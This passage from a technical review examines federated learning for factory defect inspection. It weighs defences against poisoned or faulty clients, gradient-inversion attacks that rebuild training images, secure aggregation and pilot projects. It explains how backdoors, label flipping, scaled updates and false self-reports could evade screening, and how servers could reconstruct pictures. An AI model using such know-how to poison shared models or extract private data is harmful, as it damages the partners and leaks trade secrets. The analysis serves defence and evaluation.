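| Average, no attack | 67.3% | 89.2% | 98.4% |
| Average | 31.8% | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| Median | 33.2% | 35.8% | 41.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 65.1% | 43.1% | 49.8% |
| Loss-based clustering | 64.9% | 88.7% | 98.4% |

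Multi-Krum did about as well as loss-based clustering against reversed updates and random noise, but it needed the server to know the number of bad clients. With label flipping, the five malicious updates could be more similar to each other than the honest ones were.

The test was easier than a factory setting because all the clients had the same mix of images and the trusted set was large. By the stated split, the trusted set had 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, as many as each client held, and 4,000 for the other two datasets, two thirds as many as each client held. NEU-CLS has only 1,800 images in total. Loss-based clustering always forms two groups, so it drops at least one client whenever the losses differ. This did almost no harm in the test, where clients had similar data, but in a consortium the dropped client could be the one with the rare product.

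### Who could supply the images?

A consortium could get trusted images from several sources, each with a drawback. The party that runs the server, perhaps a research institute or a maker of inspection equipment, is the natural choice to hold them, but it probably has no defective parts of its own and would have to photograph samples from the members. Public collections such as NEU-CLS are free, but their images were taken with different cameras and lighting from those in the plants.

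Kritharakis and colleagues suggest that a trusted client could act as the server. The other factories would then depend on that client's products, inspectors and honesty. If its products show only two of the six defect types, the server cannot evaluate updates for the other four.

Each member could also donate a few images. Twenty images of each of six defect types make 120, a small part of their archives, but firms may be least willing to share images of rare defects. A hostile member could mislabel its images, so inspectors from several plants should check every label. This would also reveal honest disagreements about what counts as crazing before they affect training.

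The hardest case is a defect that occurs at only one plant. The trusted images of it must come from that plant, so they can't reveal its labelling errors unless someone else examines the parts. Inspectors could make some defects on purpose, such as scratches, but rolled-in scale would be hard to imitate.

### Letting each factory test the new model

A factory can also test the new shared model on its own labelled images before using it in production. The images stay on site, and the test covers the defects, cameras and lighting that matter there. The test works even if the server is compromised.

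A plant may have too few images of each defect to test a new model reliably. Suppose the current model recognises 90 per cent of scratches. A plant keeps 20 scratch images out of training and rejects a new model that recognises fewer than 15 of them.

| True share of scratches the new model recognises | Chance that the plant rejects it |
|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 1% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 98% |

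The test catches an attack that ruins accuracy on a class but usually misses a moderate drop. The plant should also compare each new model with the best one it has accepted, because an attacker can lower the accuracy a little at a time if each model is compared only with the previous one.

A plant that rejects a new model should keep its old one, without affecting the other plants. If one plant could veto a model for all of them, a hostile plant could stop all progress by rejecting every version. A majority vote avoids this but can overrule the only plant with evidence of a problem. If only one of five plants sees scratches and the new model can't recognise them, the other four will notice nothing wrong and vote to accept it.

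A local test will miss a backdoor if none of the plant's images contains the trigger. It also inherits the plant's own labelling errors.

### Three tests on industrial data

Some industrial tests of screening use sensor readings and electrical signals, which are easier to obtain than pictures of defects. The study of titanium printing by Ahmmed and colleagues most closely resembles a factory consortium. When one of its five simulated factories mislabelled normal readings, MUD-HoG raised the shared model's accuracy from 35.07 to 98.05 per cent by removing suspicious factories.

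These figures are weaker evidence of detection than they seem. The attacked factory was already the weakest, with 45.27 per cent accuracy on its own before the attack. The method also excluded an honest factory that had reached only 50.33 per cent on its own. The remaining three had each reached at least 96.48 per cent. The paper gives no result for all five factories without an attack, so part of the rise to 98.05 per cent may come from leaving out the two factories with difficult data.

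Ahmmed and colleagues also departed from the original MUD-HoG by comparing the angles between updates and grouping the updates by hierarchical clustering. Accuracy was identical to two decimal places in all five rounds, so the rounds probably repeated one calculation and the gradient histories had no effect. The reported F1 score of 0.80 is too low for an accuracy of 98.05 per cent, possibly because the accuracy covers only the three remaining factories while the F1 score covers all five.

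*BR-MTFL*, by You, Yang and colleagues, presents a framework for high-speed trains that addresses honest clients whose updates mislead the others. Nine simulated clients classified the motor current from a test rig that reproduces a train's drive system. The ten conditions were normal running and three faults at three levels of severity, and each client had eight or nine of them. The clients shared the part of the network that extracts features and kept their own classifiers. In each round, the server split the clients into two groups and left out the smaller group if it had fewer than three members.

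Average accuracy was 81.19 per cent when each client trained alone, 86.70 per cent when they shared the feature extractor without screening, and 99.49 per cent with screening. Leaving out honest clients may have done little harm because they still received the shared extractor and could fit their own classifier to it. After nine rounds, the full framework reached 99.28 per cent, compared with 97.77 per cent for the best other method. The comparison ended when all the framework's clients had passed 98 per cent, so slower methods had no time to catch up.

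The study included no attacker, and the screening rule would be easy to evade. Three malicious clients that formed their own group would be kept, although a group of two would be excluded. The clients also compare the shared model with their local one on their own data, and the server gives more weight to clients whose local model does better. A client that lied about the result could nearly double its weight in nine rounds.

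In *Secure PDM*, Jahani, Moshiri and Khalaj (2025) studied predictive maintenance, which estimates when a machine will fail. Their server learns the normal pattern of updates from an initial set known to be good, then flags updates that deviate from it. Each valid update adds one point to a client's score, and each flagged update subtracts ten. The server removes clients with negative scores and weights the others by the exponential of their score.

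When four of the ten clients were bad, accuracy in predicting machine failures was 84.1 per cent without a defence, 89.4 per cent with the trimmed mean and 89.83 per cent with the scores. Only about 3 per cent of the records in the public dataset are failures. Unless the researchers rebalanced the data, a model that never predicted a failure would be about 97 per cent accurate, so it is hard to tell from these figures how many failures were missed.

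The second test is more informative. The server estimated the remaining life of bearings from vibration readings. The typical error rose from 67 with no bad clients to 409 when 40 per cent of clients were bad. Krum reduced this to 167, and the scores reduced it to 97.

### Correcting, excluding and rolling back

The right response to a flagged client depends on whether it is faulty or malicious, and the partners often can't tell which from its updates alone. In a consortium, they can call the plant. Someone should first inspect the client's camera, its software and a sample of its labels.

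Reducing a client's weight makes sense when its images are poor, because the data may still be useful, as the blurred pictures were in the tests by Li, Funk and colleagues. It works less well for wrong labels, since a consistent error at half weight still pushes the model in the wrong direction. A plant with wrong labels should stop sending updates until it has corrected them. A malicious client should get no weight at all, because it can enlarge its updates to make up for a reduction.

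The methods differ greatly in how they treat a plant that has repaired a fault.

| Method | What the server remembers | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| MUD-HoG, short history | The last three updates | No trace after three rounds |
| MUD-HoG, long history | The sum of all updates | After 50 bad rounds and 50 good ones, half the updates in the sum are still bad |
| Loss trends | A counter that runs down | Full weight after a set number of normal rounds |
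| FLARE | A reputation score | Weight can recover |
| Points for valid and flagged updates | The running total | About a 60,000th of the weight of a client without a flag, permanently |

The last row follows from the scoring rule of Jahani and colleagues. One flagged update puts a client 11 points behind the others, which leaves it with about 1/60,000 (e⁻¹¹) of their weight. The gap never closes, because every client with valid updates gains one point per round. This deters attackers, but a single false alarm would in effect expel an honest factory. Counting only recent rounds is less harsh on honest factories, but it lets an attacker behave well until the flagged update no longer counts.

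Excluding a client doesn't remove what it has already done to the model. Subtracting its old updates gives the wrong result because the honest clients have been reacting to them. Suppose the best value of one parameter is 1 and training starts from 0. In each round, three honest factories each return an update of half the remaining distance to 1, and a hostile one returns −1. With equal weights, the shared value reaches only 0.25 after three rounds, instead of the 0.88 it would have reached without the hostile factory. Each honest factory's updates in those rounds were 0.50, 0.44 and 0.40. If the server removes the hostile updates and adds up the average honest update from each round, it gets 1.34, which is too high.

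In this example, continuing without the hostile factory works better than rolling back. The value rises from 0.25 to 0.63, 0.81 and 0.91 in the next three rounds, while going back to the start and repeating the three rounds would give 0.88. Ordinary training corrects errors that show up on the honest clients' images, which is why the model of Tolpegin and colleagues recovered once the label flipping stopped.

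Further training removes a backdoor slowly, if at all, because honest images may never contain the trigger. It is safer to return to a saved model from before the bad client's first suspicious update and train again without that client. With ResNet-18, saving the shared model after each of 200 rounds takes 9 GB. Saving every update from 20 factories takes about 180 GB more, but would let the partners go back later and look for when the attack began.

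The partners must also choose how far to roll back the model. MUD-HoG needs at least four rounds to identify a bad client, so the attack or fault will have begun before the alarm. For a broken camera, the plant's maintenance log may give the date. If an attacker behaved well at first, only a model from before that client joined is certain to exclude its poisoned updates.

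## Does keeping updates secret disable the defences?

Robust aggregation and client screening both require the server to read each client's update. Factories may not want to allow this, because an update can contain enough information to reconstruct the training images. Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of all updates, removes most of this risk but also hides bad clients. Some systems can check updates without revealing them, but many were designed for large numbers of phones, and only a few suit a handful of factories.

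### How an update can give away a picture

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a number called the bias, and passes on the total only if it is positive. A training step on one picture changes each weight in proportion to c times its pixel, and the bias in proportion to c, where c measures the neuron's effect on the error. Dividing a weight's change by the bias's change gives the pixel. For example, if c is 0.05 and the pixel is 0.8, the changes are proportional to 0.04 and 0.05, and their ratio is 0.8.

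With two pictures, the changes are added together. If the second has a pixel of 0.2 and a c of 0.15, the totals are 0.07 and 0.20, and their ratio, 0.35, matches neither picture. However, another neuron may respond only to the second picture. The server can then recover that picture exactly, calculate its share of every total and subtract it to recover the first picture too.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, repeated this subtraction until they could recover no more pictures. They recovered unusual pictures first, because these activate neurons that few others do. In a factory's archive, those might well be the pictures of defects. The attack also recovers each picture's label, so a competitor would learn what the plant had found wrong with the part.

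Most image classifiers start with convolutional layers, and this shortcut has not been shown to work on them. An attacker can instead start from random noise, calculate the update it would produce, and adjust the noise until that update matches the real one. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested this method under conditions that favoured the attacker. The table combines both studies. In every case, the client sent the result of a single training step.

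| Network | Pictures in the step | What the server recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, ImageNet photographs | 64 | 99.7% of the pictures |
| The same | 128 | 94.7% |
| The same | 256 | 17.5% |
| ResNet-18, standard design, CIFAR-10 | 16 | Nothing recognisable |
| The same, with fixed normalisation | 16 | Recognisable pictures |
| ResNet-18, with layers in a different order | 16 | Recognisable pictures |
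| Swin-T, a modern network, ImageNet | 1 | Coarse shapes and colours |
| The same | 2 | Almost pure noise |
| Four other modern networks, ImageNet | 1 | Faint colour at most |

Normalisation layers rescale the signal inside the network. They normally use the average and spread of the current pictures, which makes the calculation hard to reverse. Using fixed values instead made the standard ResNet-18 vulnerable, so a factory that freezes these layers to train on few pictures may increase its risk. Valadi and colleagues, several of whom work for the federated-learning company Scaleout Systems, tried only one target in each setting and judged success partly by eye. They caution that small networks and low-resolution images, which are common in medical imaging, resemble the cases in which the attack worked. Many defect classifiers also use small networks and low-resolution images.

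Ordinary federated averaging gives further protection because each client takes many training steps before sending its update. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this weakens gradient matching, as do larger batches, higher resolution and several images with the same label. A server that secretly alters the model can recover much more, but clients can detect the changes by inspecting the model they receive.

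Exchanging only a small part of the network doesn't guarantee secrecy. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reconstructs images from vision transformers whose clients train only small added matrices, with 4 or 16 pictures in a single step. Guo and colleagues, however, found that attacks on this type of training worked on small images and failed on large ones. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size either, as Bouros and Liavas (2026) report in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that a moderate overestimate generally doesn't harm the attack. But the method in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) assumes far fewer pictures in a batch than classes, which rarely holds with six defect types.

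### Reconstructing images of chips

The test closest to a factory's situation concerns hardware assurance, which means checking that a chip contains exactly what its designer intended. Inspectors remove the chip's layers one by one and photograph each with an electron microscope. A neural network then marks the circuit structures in the pictures. Companies are reluctant to pool these pictures because they show the chip's design.

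In *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026) generated 100 synthetic pictures of one layer of a 32-nanometre chip. They gave ten pictures to each of nine simulated clients and kept ten for testing. They scored the overlap between the marked and true structures, with 1 for a perfect match. One client training alone scored 0.935, nine clients training together scored 0.955, and a model trained on all 90 pictures in one place scored 0.957. The gain from federation was small but consistent over five runs, and all clients had the same kind of picture.

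Lee and colleagues then had the server attack a client. They subtracted the old parameters from the new ones to estimate the gradient, and used gradient matching to rebuild the picture. Over 100 pictures, the average structural similarity to the original was 0.29, where 1 means identical. The typical pixel error was also about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large because the originals' structures and background differ by only about 60 of 255 grey levels, or 0.24 before any contrast stretching. The evidence that the attack succeeded therefore comes from the published examples, in which Lee and colleagues consider even the worst reconstruction recognisable.

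The attacked client had trained on one picture for one step, whereas the clients in the accuracy test took ten steps on ten pictures in each round. The study therefore does not show that the server could have reconstructed pictures from the federation that scored well. It also did not test any defence.

According to Lee and colleagues, even an imperfect picture of a chip can reveal its technology generation, the size of the connections between layers, and parts of the layout. A competitor could use these details to copy the chip, and a saboteur could use them to look for weak points. A close-up of scratched steel reveals much less about the product, though with its label it shows what kind of defect the plant produces. A picture of a whole new part could reveal its shape before launch.

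Keeping updates secret does not prevent leaks from the finished model. Lee and colleagues describe membership inference, in which an attacker gives a model a known picture and judges from the model's confidence whether the picture was in the training data. Any partner could try this on the finished model to find out, for example, which chip technology another partner had used.

### How masks cancel in the sum

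In secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for each parameter. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. In the three-factory example, the weighted updates are +0.06 for A, −0.03 for B and +0.02 for C, which add up to 0.05. Suppose A and B agree on 7.31, A and C on 2.58, and B and C on 4.12.

| Factory | Weighted update | Masks | What the server receives |
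|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.06 | +7.31 + 2.58 | 9.95 |
| B | −0.03 | −7.31 + 4.12 | −3.22 |
| C | +0.02 | −2.58 − 4.12 | −6.68 |
| Sum | +0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The server gets the correct sum but learns nothing else about the individual updates. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number below that limit.

The median of the three masked values is −3.22, which is meaningless. Krum would compare distances between random numbers. If a software error at C multiplies its update by a hundred, the server receives −4.70 from C instead of −6.68. Both values look random, and the shared parameter rises from 0.50 to 2.53, as it did without masks. The server can still test the new shared model on trusted images and reject the round, and each factory can test it on its own images, but nobody can tell which client caused the problem.

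If C disconnects after the masks are agreed, A's and B's values add up to 6.73, because C's masks no longer cancel. Practical protocols therefore let the remaining clients reconstruct the missing masks. The protocol in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Rapetti and Tucci, 2026) uses several aggregators and keeps working when some of them stop or cheat. Its extra traffic grows with the number of aggregators, not clients.

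Secrecy also depends on which parties collude. In a federation of four, a server that colludes with two members can subtract their updates from the total and learn the sum of the other two. If it colludes with three, it learns the fourth member's update exactly.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A client can prove that its update is within a size limit without revealing the update. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) have each client send a commitment along with its masked update. The commitment hides the update's values from the server and prevents the client from changing them later. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the values are within the limit and reveals nothing else about them. Commitments can be added together, so the server can also check that the masks cancelled properly. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary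 Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) includes proofs that can identify a client whose masks do not match its partners'.

The server still has to choose the limit on update length. Lycklama and colleagues had clients report the length of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median reported length. They first tested limits without the cryptography, on CIFAR-10 with 40 of 100 clients in each round. Without a limit, one malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 100, but this attack failed once a limit was applied.

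The limit did not stop an attacker who targeted rare pictures and took part in every round. This single malicious client taught the model to classify one airline's planes as trucks, and the honest clients had no pictures of those planes with which to correct the error. The attack's success rate reached 50 per cent after about 500 rounds, and a similar attack on digits reached it after about 75. Lycklama and colleagues consider this attack less worrying in practice because a phone is unlikely to take part in every round. A factory normally does. In a group of four, each factory also supplies 25 per cent of the updates, compared with 2.5 per cent for the malicious client in this test. Pictures of a defect that occurs at only one plant are the kind of rare pictures the attack needs.

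*Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025), designed for federations of many small devices, gives an idea of how much computing time and data clients currently need. For a model with roughly 1,000 parameters, a client computes for about 1.1 seconds and sends 166 KB. For 16,000 parameters, it computes for 15 seconds and sends 660 KB. Ma and colleagues measured these times on one thread of a laptop-class processor and consider very large models out of scope. If time and data grew in proportion to the number of parameters, ResNet-18, with 11.2 million, would take almost three hours and 460 MB per client in every round, compared with 45 MB for a plain upload. If the factories trained only the last layer, with its 2,052 parameters, each client would need less than four seconds.

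Four factories could not use Armadillo as it stands, because it relies on a committee of about 512 clients to remove the masks. They could use pairwise masks with size proofs, as in RoFL. Ma and colleagues criticise RoFL because the server must abandon the round when a client cheats. Repeating a round is a minor inconvenience for a few factories that know one another.

### Running other checks on hidden updates

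Limits on update size do not catch a plant that mislabels scratches. EIFFeL, a system from 2022, can run more demanding checks. Each client splits its update into random pieces and gives one to every other client. A few pieces reveal nothing about the update, but the clients can together use their pieces to calculate whether it passes an agreed test, such as a comparison with an update computed from trusted images.

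Ma and colleagues rule out EIFFeL for phones because the load on each client grows with the square of the number of clients. At that rate, each client in a federation of 1,000 carries 62,500 times the load of a client in a federation of four, so EIFFeL might be practical for a small federation of factories. It protects a federation only if fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) applies nearest-neighbour mixing and a robust rule, such as Krum, to hidden updates. With b bad clients and z clients that pool what they see to spy on others, it needs

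n > max{3b, 2(z + b)}

Four companies can tolerate one bad member or one spy, but they need a fifth to tolerate one of each.

Several servers can also do the checking together. In *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each client splits its update among at least three servers, most of which must be honest. The servers jointly group the updates by similarity and average each group separately, so that bad updates don't mix with honest ones. This can work even when most clients are malicious. Accuracy averaged about 0.8 points below that of plain federated averaging without attacks, and targeted attacks succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time.

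For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a round took 48 seconds and generated 5,909 MB of traffic, compared with 24 seconds and 758 MB without protection. Over 200 rounds, traffic would total about 1.2 TB instead of 150 GB. Companies with good network connections could manage the larger amount.

Grouping creates its own risks in a small federation. Wang and colleagues point out that if an honest client is grouped with malicious ones, they can subtract their own updates from the group's result and expose the honest client's update. A plant with a rare product could also end up alone in its group and gain nothing from the federation.

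In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), one server holds the masked updates while a second supplies the weights and the weighted sum of the masks. The updates stay secret only if the servers don't collude and both follow the protocol. Ma and colleagues object that this is hard to ensure when one organisation owns both servers. It would be easier to ensure in a consortium of competitors, since two of them could each run a server.

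A single server can also check encrypted updates. Tang and colleagues built a private version of their screening method with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on numbers that stay encrypted. The private version still needs trusted images at the server.

The factories could instead use trusted hardware, such as a secure enclave. This is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The enclave could run any robust rule on the factories' updates and release only the result. This avoids most of the cryptographic overhead, but the factories must trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. There appear to be no published tests of this approach on industrial defect images.

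A compromise with less overhead is to hide updates within groups. The server learns only each group's sum and takes the median across groups, as in bucketing. *DSFL* (2025) combines group-based secure aggregation with two servers. Groups of two again require at least six factories.

Bucketing shuffles the groups in every round, which undermines the secrecy. If the server learns the sums A + B, A + C and B + C of three plants' updates in successive rounds, and the updates change little between rounds, it can solve for all three. Fixed groups prevent this, but then a plant always shares a group with the same partner and loses its influence whenever that partner sends bad updates.

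### What noise does to attackers and to rare defects

Differential privacy limits how much any one picture can affect what leaves the plant. In each training step, the client shortens each picture's contribution to a maximum length C, averages the contributions, and adds random noise to every parameter. A standard formula for the noise's standard deviation is

σ = (C/m) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where m is the number of pictures. Leaving out one picture changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

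The noise affects small image sets most, because it shrinks only as m grows. The table gives the typical length of the noise across all parameters for one training step, with C = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.001. The averaged contribution that the noise has to hide can't be longer than 1.

| Pictures at the plant | All of ResNet-18 | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| 63 (an equal share of the steel images among 20 clients) | 200 | 2.7 |
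| 1,000 | 13 | 0.17 |

Because the noise is random, it partly cancels over many steps and clients, so training can succeed even when the noise is larger than the signal. However, keeping the same ε over more steps requires more noise in each step. A defect with six pictures among 63 contributes at most about 0.1 to the average, so the noise obscures it at levels far too low to affect the common classes. Accuracy in the adhesive test by Peres and colleagues fell as they added noise, but no published test seems to measure the effect on rare defects.

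Noise makes reconstruction harder, but it can also help a malicious client damage the model. That client can leave the noise out, while the honest clients' noise makes their updates differ more, so small malicious deviations are harder to detect. Even if the plants train only the last layer, the noise for 63 pictures exceeds the spread that Krum's guarantee allows among honest updates.

Noise that the server adds after combining the updates, as in FLAME, can weaken a backdoor but does not hide the updates from the server. Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to make rare backdoors harder to plant because it limits how well a model memorises rare pictures. For the same reason, it makes rare defects harder to learn.

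### Four companies or one company's plants

A company that federates its own plants has little reason to hide updates from a server it runs itself, unless a plant makes parts for customers whose contracts restrict who may see those parts. The company already owns the pictures, and it can use the median, Krum, client histories and trusted images without cryptographic overhead. It should still encrypt the connections, since an intruder who intercepts an update could try to reconstruct pictures from it.

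Four companies under contract have to decide whom to trust.

| Arrangement | Protection against one bad member | What would expose a company's update |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral operator reads all updates | Any robust rule or screening method that works with four clients | A dishonest or hacked operator |
| Secure aggregation | None beyond tests of the shared model | The server colluding with the other three members |
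| Secure aggregation with size proofs | Blocks oversized updates only | The same |
| Members check one another's hidden updates | Any test the members agree on | Enough members pooling their pieces |
| Three servers check hidden updates | Separates updates that stand out | Two servers colluding |

For pictures of ordinary surface defects, a neutral operator is probably the best choice. The most likely problem is a plant with wrong labels or a faulty camera, and the operator can trace it only by seeing separate updates. The projects that Kuo and colleagues studied already had one trusted party running the server. The members can lower the risk of reconstruction by using a standard network, large batches and several local passes. The contract can also require the operator to delete each update once the period for tracing a fault has passed.

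Keeping updates secret matters more when the images are trade secrets, as with chip layouts or unreleased parts. Contracts offer little protection in these cases, because a company may never find out that someone reconstructed its design. Using several servers run by different members, or having the members check updates jointly, would then be worth the extra effort. If the partners can't agree on either, secure aggregation with a limit on the size of each update still stops the crudest attacks, but each company has to test every new model on its own images before using it.

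## What has been shown outside the laboratory?

Nearly all the evidence on poisoned or faulty clients comes from simulations in which one computer acts as every factory. Two pieces of work come closer to production. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) used pictures from a circuit-board assembly line to test a way of paying federated clients. In MUSKETEER, an EU-funded research project, the Italian robot maker Comau used federated learning to judge spot welds on car parts. Neither published account describes an attack on the factory model.

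### How close each test comes to a production line

| Setting | Example | What was real | Bad clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on public images | PoiCGAN on steel, power-line and texture pictures | The pictures | 8 of 20 clients attack |
| Simulation on process data | Titanium printing | Sensor readings from one printer | 1 of 5 clients has false labels |
| Laboratory factory | The windshield study; Comau's robot belts | Cameras, model parts, one robot axis | None |
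| Pilot on plant data | Circuit boards; Comau's welds | Line cameras; welding robots and ultrasound tests | 1 low-quality client; no attack described |
| Line in use | None among the works discussed here | | |

The circuit-board test by Witt and colleagues is closer to a pilot than a deployment, although they describe it as a deployment in a production pipeline. The pictures come from cameras on the line, but the researchers report one training run on 672 pictures and do not say that any board was held back because of the model's results. In regular use, the shared model would decide every day which parts to ship, and the partners would retrain it as products and cameras changed.

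All the industrial tests with attackers or deliberately false labels are in the top two rows. The data in the lower rows are more realistic, but the researchers were testing whether federation improves a model or, for the circuit boards, how to pay clients. They describe no attacks.

### Paying clients whose updates agree

The circuit-board federation had five clients with an average of about 134 pictures each. The classifier was LeNet, a small image network from 1989, and its task was to detect whether a component was in place or missing. The server combined the clients' updates with FedAvg.

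Witt and colleagues designed Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement (KFCA) to pay clients for useful work without a shared test set, which is often impractical to maintain across manufacturing sites. KFCA pays a client when its update changes parameters in the same direction as other clients' updates. The server reduces each update to signs, with a plus for every parameter the update raises and a minus for every parameter it lowers, then compares clients in pairs.

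1. It picks one parameter and awards a point if the two clients' signs agree.
2. It picks two other parameters, takes one client's sign for the first and the other client's sign for the second, and subtracts a point if these agree.
3. It repeats this for many parameters and several partners, and averages the results.

The subtraction removes agreement that arises by chance. Without it, two lazy clients could collect full pay by sending a plus for every parameter.

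For example, suppose each honest client moves 80 per cent of the parameters in the right direction, the clients' errors are independent, and positive and negative signs are equally common. Two honest clients then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the signs. Chance would give 50 per cent, so each scores 0.18 points per comparison. The table shows the scores other clients would get when the server compares them with an honest one.

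| What the client sends | Signs that agree | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| An honest update | 68% | +0.18 |
| Random numbers | 50% | 0 |
| An honest update with every sign reversed | 32% | −0.18 |
| An honest update multiplied by 100 | 68% | +0.18 |

KFCA cannot replace robust aggregation, as the last row shows. A software error that multiplies an update by a hundred does not change the signs of its values, so the plant earns full pay while its update dominates the average. KFCA also leaves the model unprotected, because the server still averages every client's update, including those from clients that earn nothing.

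In the circuit-board test, KFCA paid one low-quality client less and the other four about equally. Witt and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy or the share of missing components it overlooked, so the test shows that the payments can identify a low-quality client, but not whether the shared model performed well.

Another experiment, in which clients adapted large language models to subjects such as finance and medicine, did include cheating clients. Honest clients earned between 0.21 and 0.45 points, clients that sent random numbers earned nothing, and clients that reversed their updates lost between 0.37 and 0.46 points. A client that replaced a quarter of its values with random ones lost about half its reward. Clients that sent old updates earned less the older the updates were, which would give a plant a reason to fix a bad connection.

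KFCA has the same difficulty with unusual plants as the screening methods. If one client has pictures only of class A and another only of class B, their updates agree no more often than chance, and both earn nothing. Witt and colleagues point out that no method that compares clients can avoid this, because clients without common knowledge cannot check one another. The reward also shrinks in less extreme cases. In a test on handwritten digits with five clients and very uneven mixes of classes, an honest client earned only 0.039 points. The only plant that sees rolled-in scale could therefore earn about as much as one that sends random numbers, although its pictures may be the most valuable in the federation.

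For a consortium, the scheme is more useful as an incentive than as a defence. Firms that earn money from good updates have a reason to clean their camera lenses and check their labels. Witt and colleagues prove that honesty is the most profitable strategy as long as fewer than half the clients cheat, but their proof assumes two equally common classes, each equally likely to be mistaken for the other. On an assembly line, missing components are presumably much rarer than components in place.

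### Comau's belts and welds

MUSKETEER brought together 15 organisations from seven countries between 2019 and 2021, according to the International Data Spaces Association, one of the partners. It aimed to build a platform on which companies and hospitals could train shared models without disclosing their data. Such a platform would suit Comau, whose robots work in dozens of car plants. The plants' owners do not want to share their data, partly because some of them compete with one another.

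Bonura, Dalle Carbonare and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Technologies for Trusted Data Spaces*, describe two applications. The more fully documented one concerns the belts inside robot joints, which slacken with use. Operators have to check them by hand, sometimes stopping production. The researchers built a test stand that copies one robot axis, with a motor, a belt, a gearbox and a weight, and also simulated the same axis. Each version repeated a 24-second movement about 6,000 times at each of three belt tensions, or five days of continuous running in total. The researchers calculated 141 features from the signals of each movement. The real stand in Turin and the simulated one in Palermo represented two customers' plants.

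| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated stand only | 81% |
| Real stand only | 86% |
| Both, federated | 89% |

The three-point gain over training on the real stand alone is encouraging but hard to interpret. Bonura and colleagues do not say whether the test movements came from one stand or both. If they came from both, each single-stand model was tested on movements from a stand it had not been trained on, and almost any way of combining the data would have helped. They also give no result for a model trained on all the data in one place.

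With only two clients, the server could not tell a faulty stand from a sound one by comparing their updates. Comau, which ran the server and supplied validation and test data along with the task, could have used these data to check each update, much as FLTrust does with trusted images. However, Comau was also one of the two clients, so the check would have depended on Comau's own data being correct.

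The welding application is closer to production. The model's inputs are values the robot records for each weld, such as the current between the electrodes, the resistance and the number of welds the electrodes have already made. The labels come from an ultrasound test, in which an operator holds a probe against the weld, reads a graph of the reflected sound and sorts the weld into a quality category. The model learns to predict this category so that the plant can judge every weld, not just the few that operators test. The model uses no images, but its labels depend on a person's judgement, as they do in visual inspection.

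Labels are scarce because operators test only a few critical welds of the more than 3,000 on a car body, and only on one or two of up to 400 pieces a day. Over 250 working days, that comes to 250 to 500 tested pieces per line. If one in a hundred had a bad weld, a line would collect three to five examples a year. This explains why Comau wanted plants to train a model together. It also makes a mistake at one plant more serious, since an operator who misread the graph for one kind of bad weld could supply most of the federation's examples of it.

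The published accounts give no figure for the improvement. In November 2020, Comau (2020) announced that a first test on two of its own datasets, probably the belt test, had improved accuracy, and that it now wanted to train a welding model on data from several factories. In its final press release, MUSKETEER called the classification of welds "significantly more effective and accurate" but did not state at how many plants. In the same release, a Comau manager said that the company would be able to offer customers maintenance services based on federated learning, which describes a planned service.

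The project did study attacks. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a report on threats during training and use, and another on how far a model's accuracy can be trusted given attacks and methods of detecting them. The evaluation of the manufacturing pilot is a separate report. Bonura and colleagues mention protection against data poisoning as part of the welding solution but describe no test of it on the welding data.

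The planned encryption of the welding updates would make such protection difficult. Because the plants may belong to competitors, each encrypts its updates with its own key, and the server translates between the keys. The server can add the encrypted updates but cannot read them, so it could not run the median or Krum.

The platform's server logs who sent which update and when, so partners who discover a problem later can see who took part in each round. With encrypted updates, they could not tell from the log alone whose update was bad.

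### What the common platforms offer

A consortium that does not write its own software will choose an existing platform, and most offer no protection against bad updates. Chen and colleagues listed 14 platforms, nine from companies and five from universities. All 14 have at least one privacy technique, such as encryption or added noise, but only IBM's platform, Alibaba's FederatedScope and the open-source Flower have a robust aggregation rule. The list omits some platforms, such as NVIDIA's FLARE, and platforms add functions in new versions, so a consortium should check the current documentation before it chooses.

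Krum and Bulyan, the rules that Chen and colleagues name, also suit larger federations than factories usually form, because neither gives a guarantee with four clients or fewer. Four partners would be better off with the median or the trimmed mean, each of which takes only a few lines of code to add.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of the defences, the computation they require and the extra infrastructure they need. These reasons matter for a service with millions of phones, but much less for a few factories, where even Krum's comparisons take seconds.

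### Do laboratory attacks exaggerate the danger?

Another possible reason is that platform developers consider the danger small. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues studied untargeted attacks under conditions they considered realistic for production systems. They concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with simple defences that need little computation. Two of them had introduced the Min-Max attack a year earlier, so they knew how much damage an attack can do under assumptions that favour the attacker.

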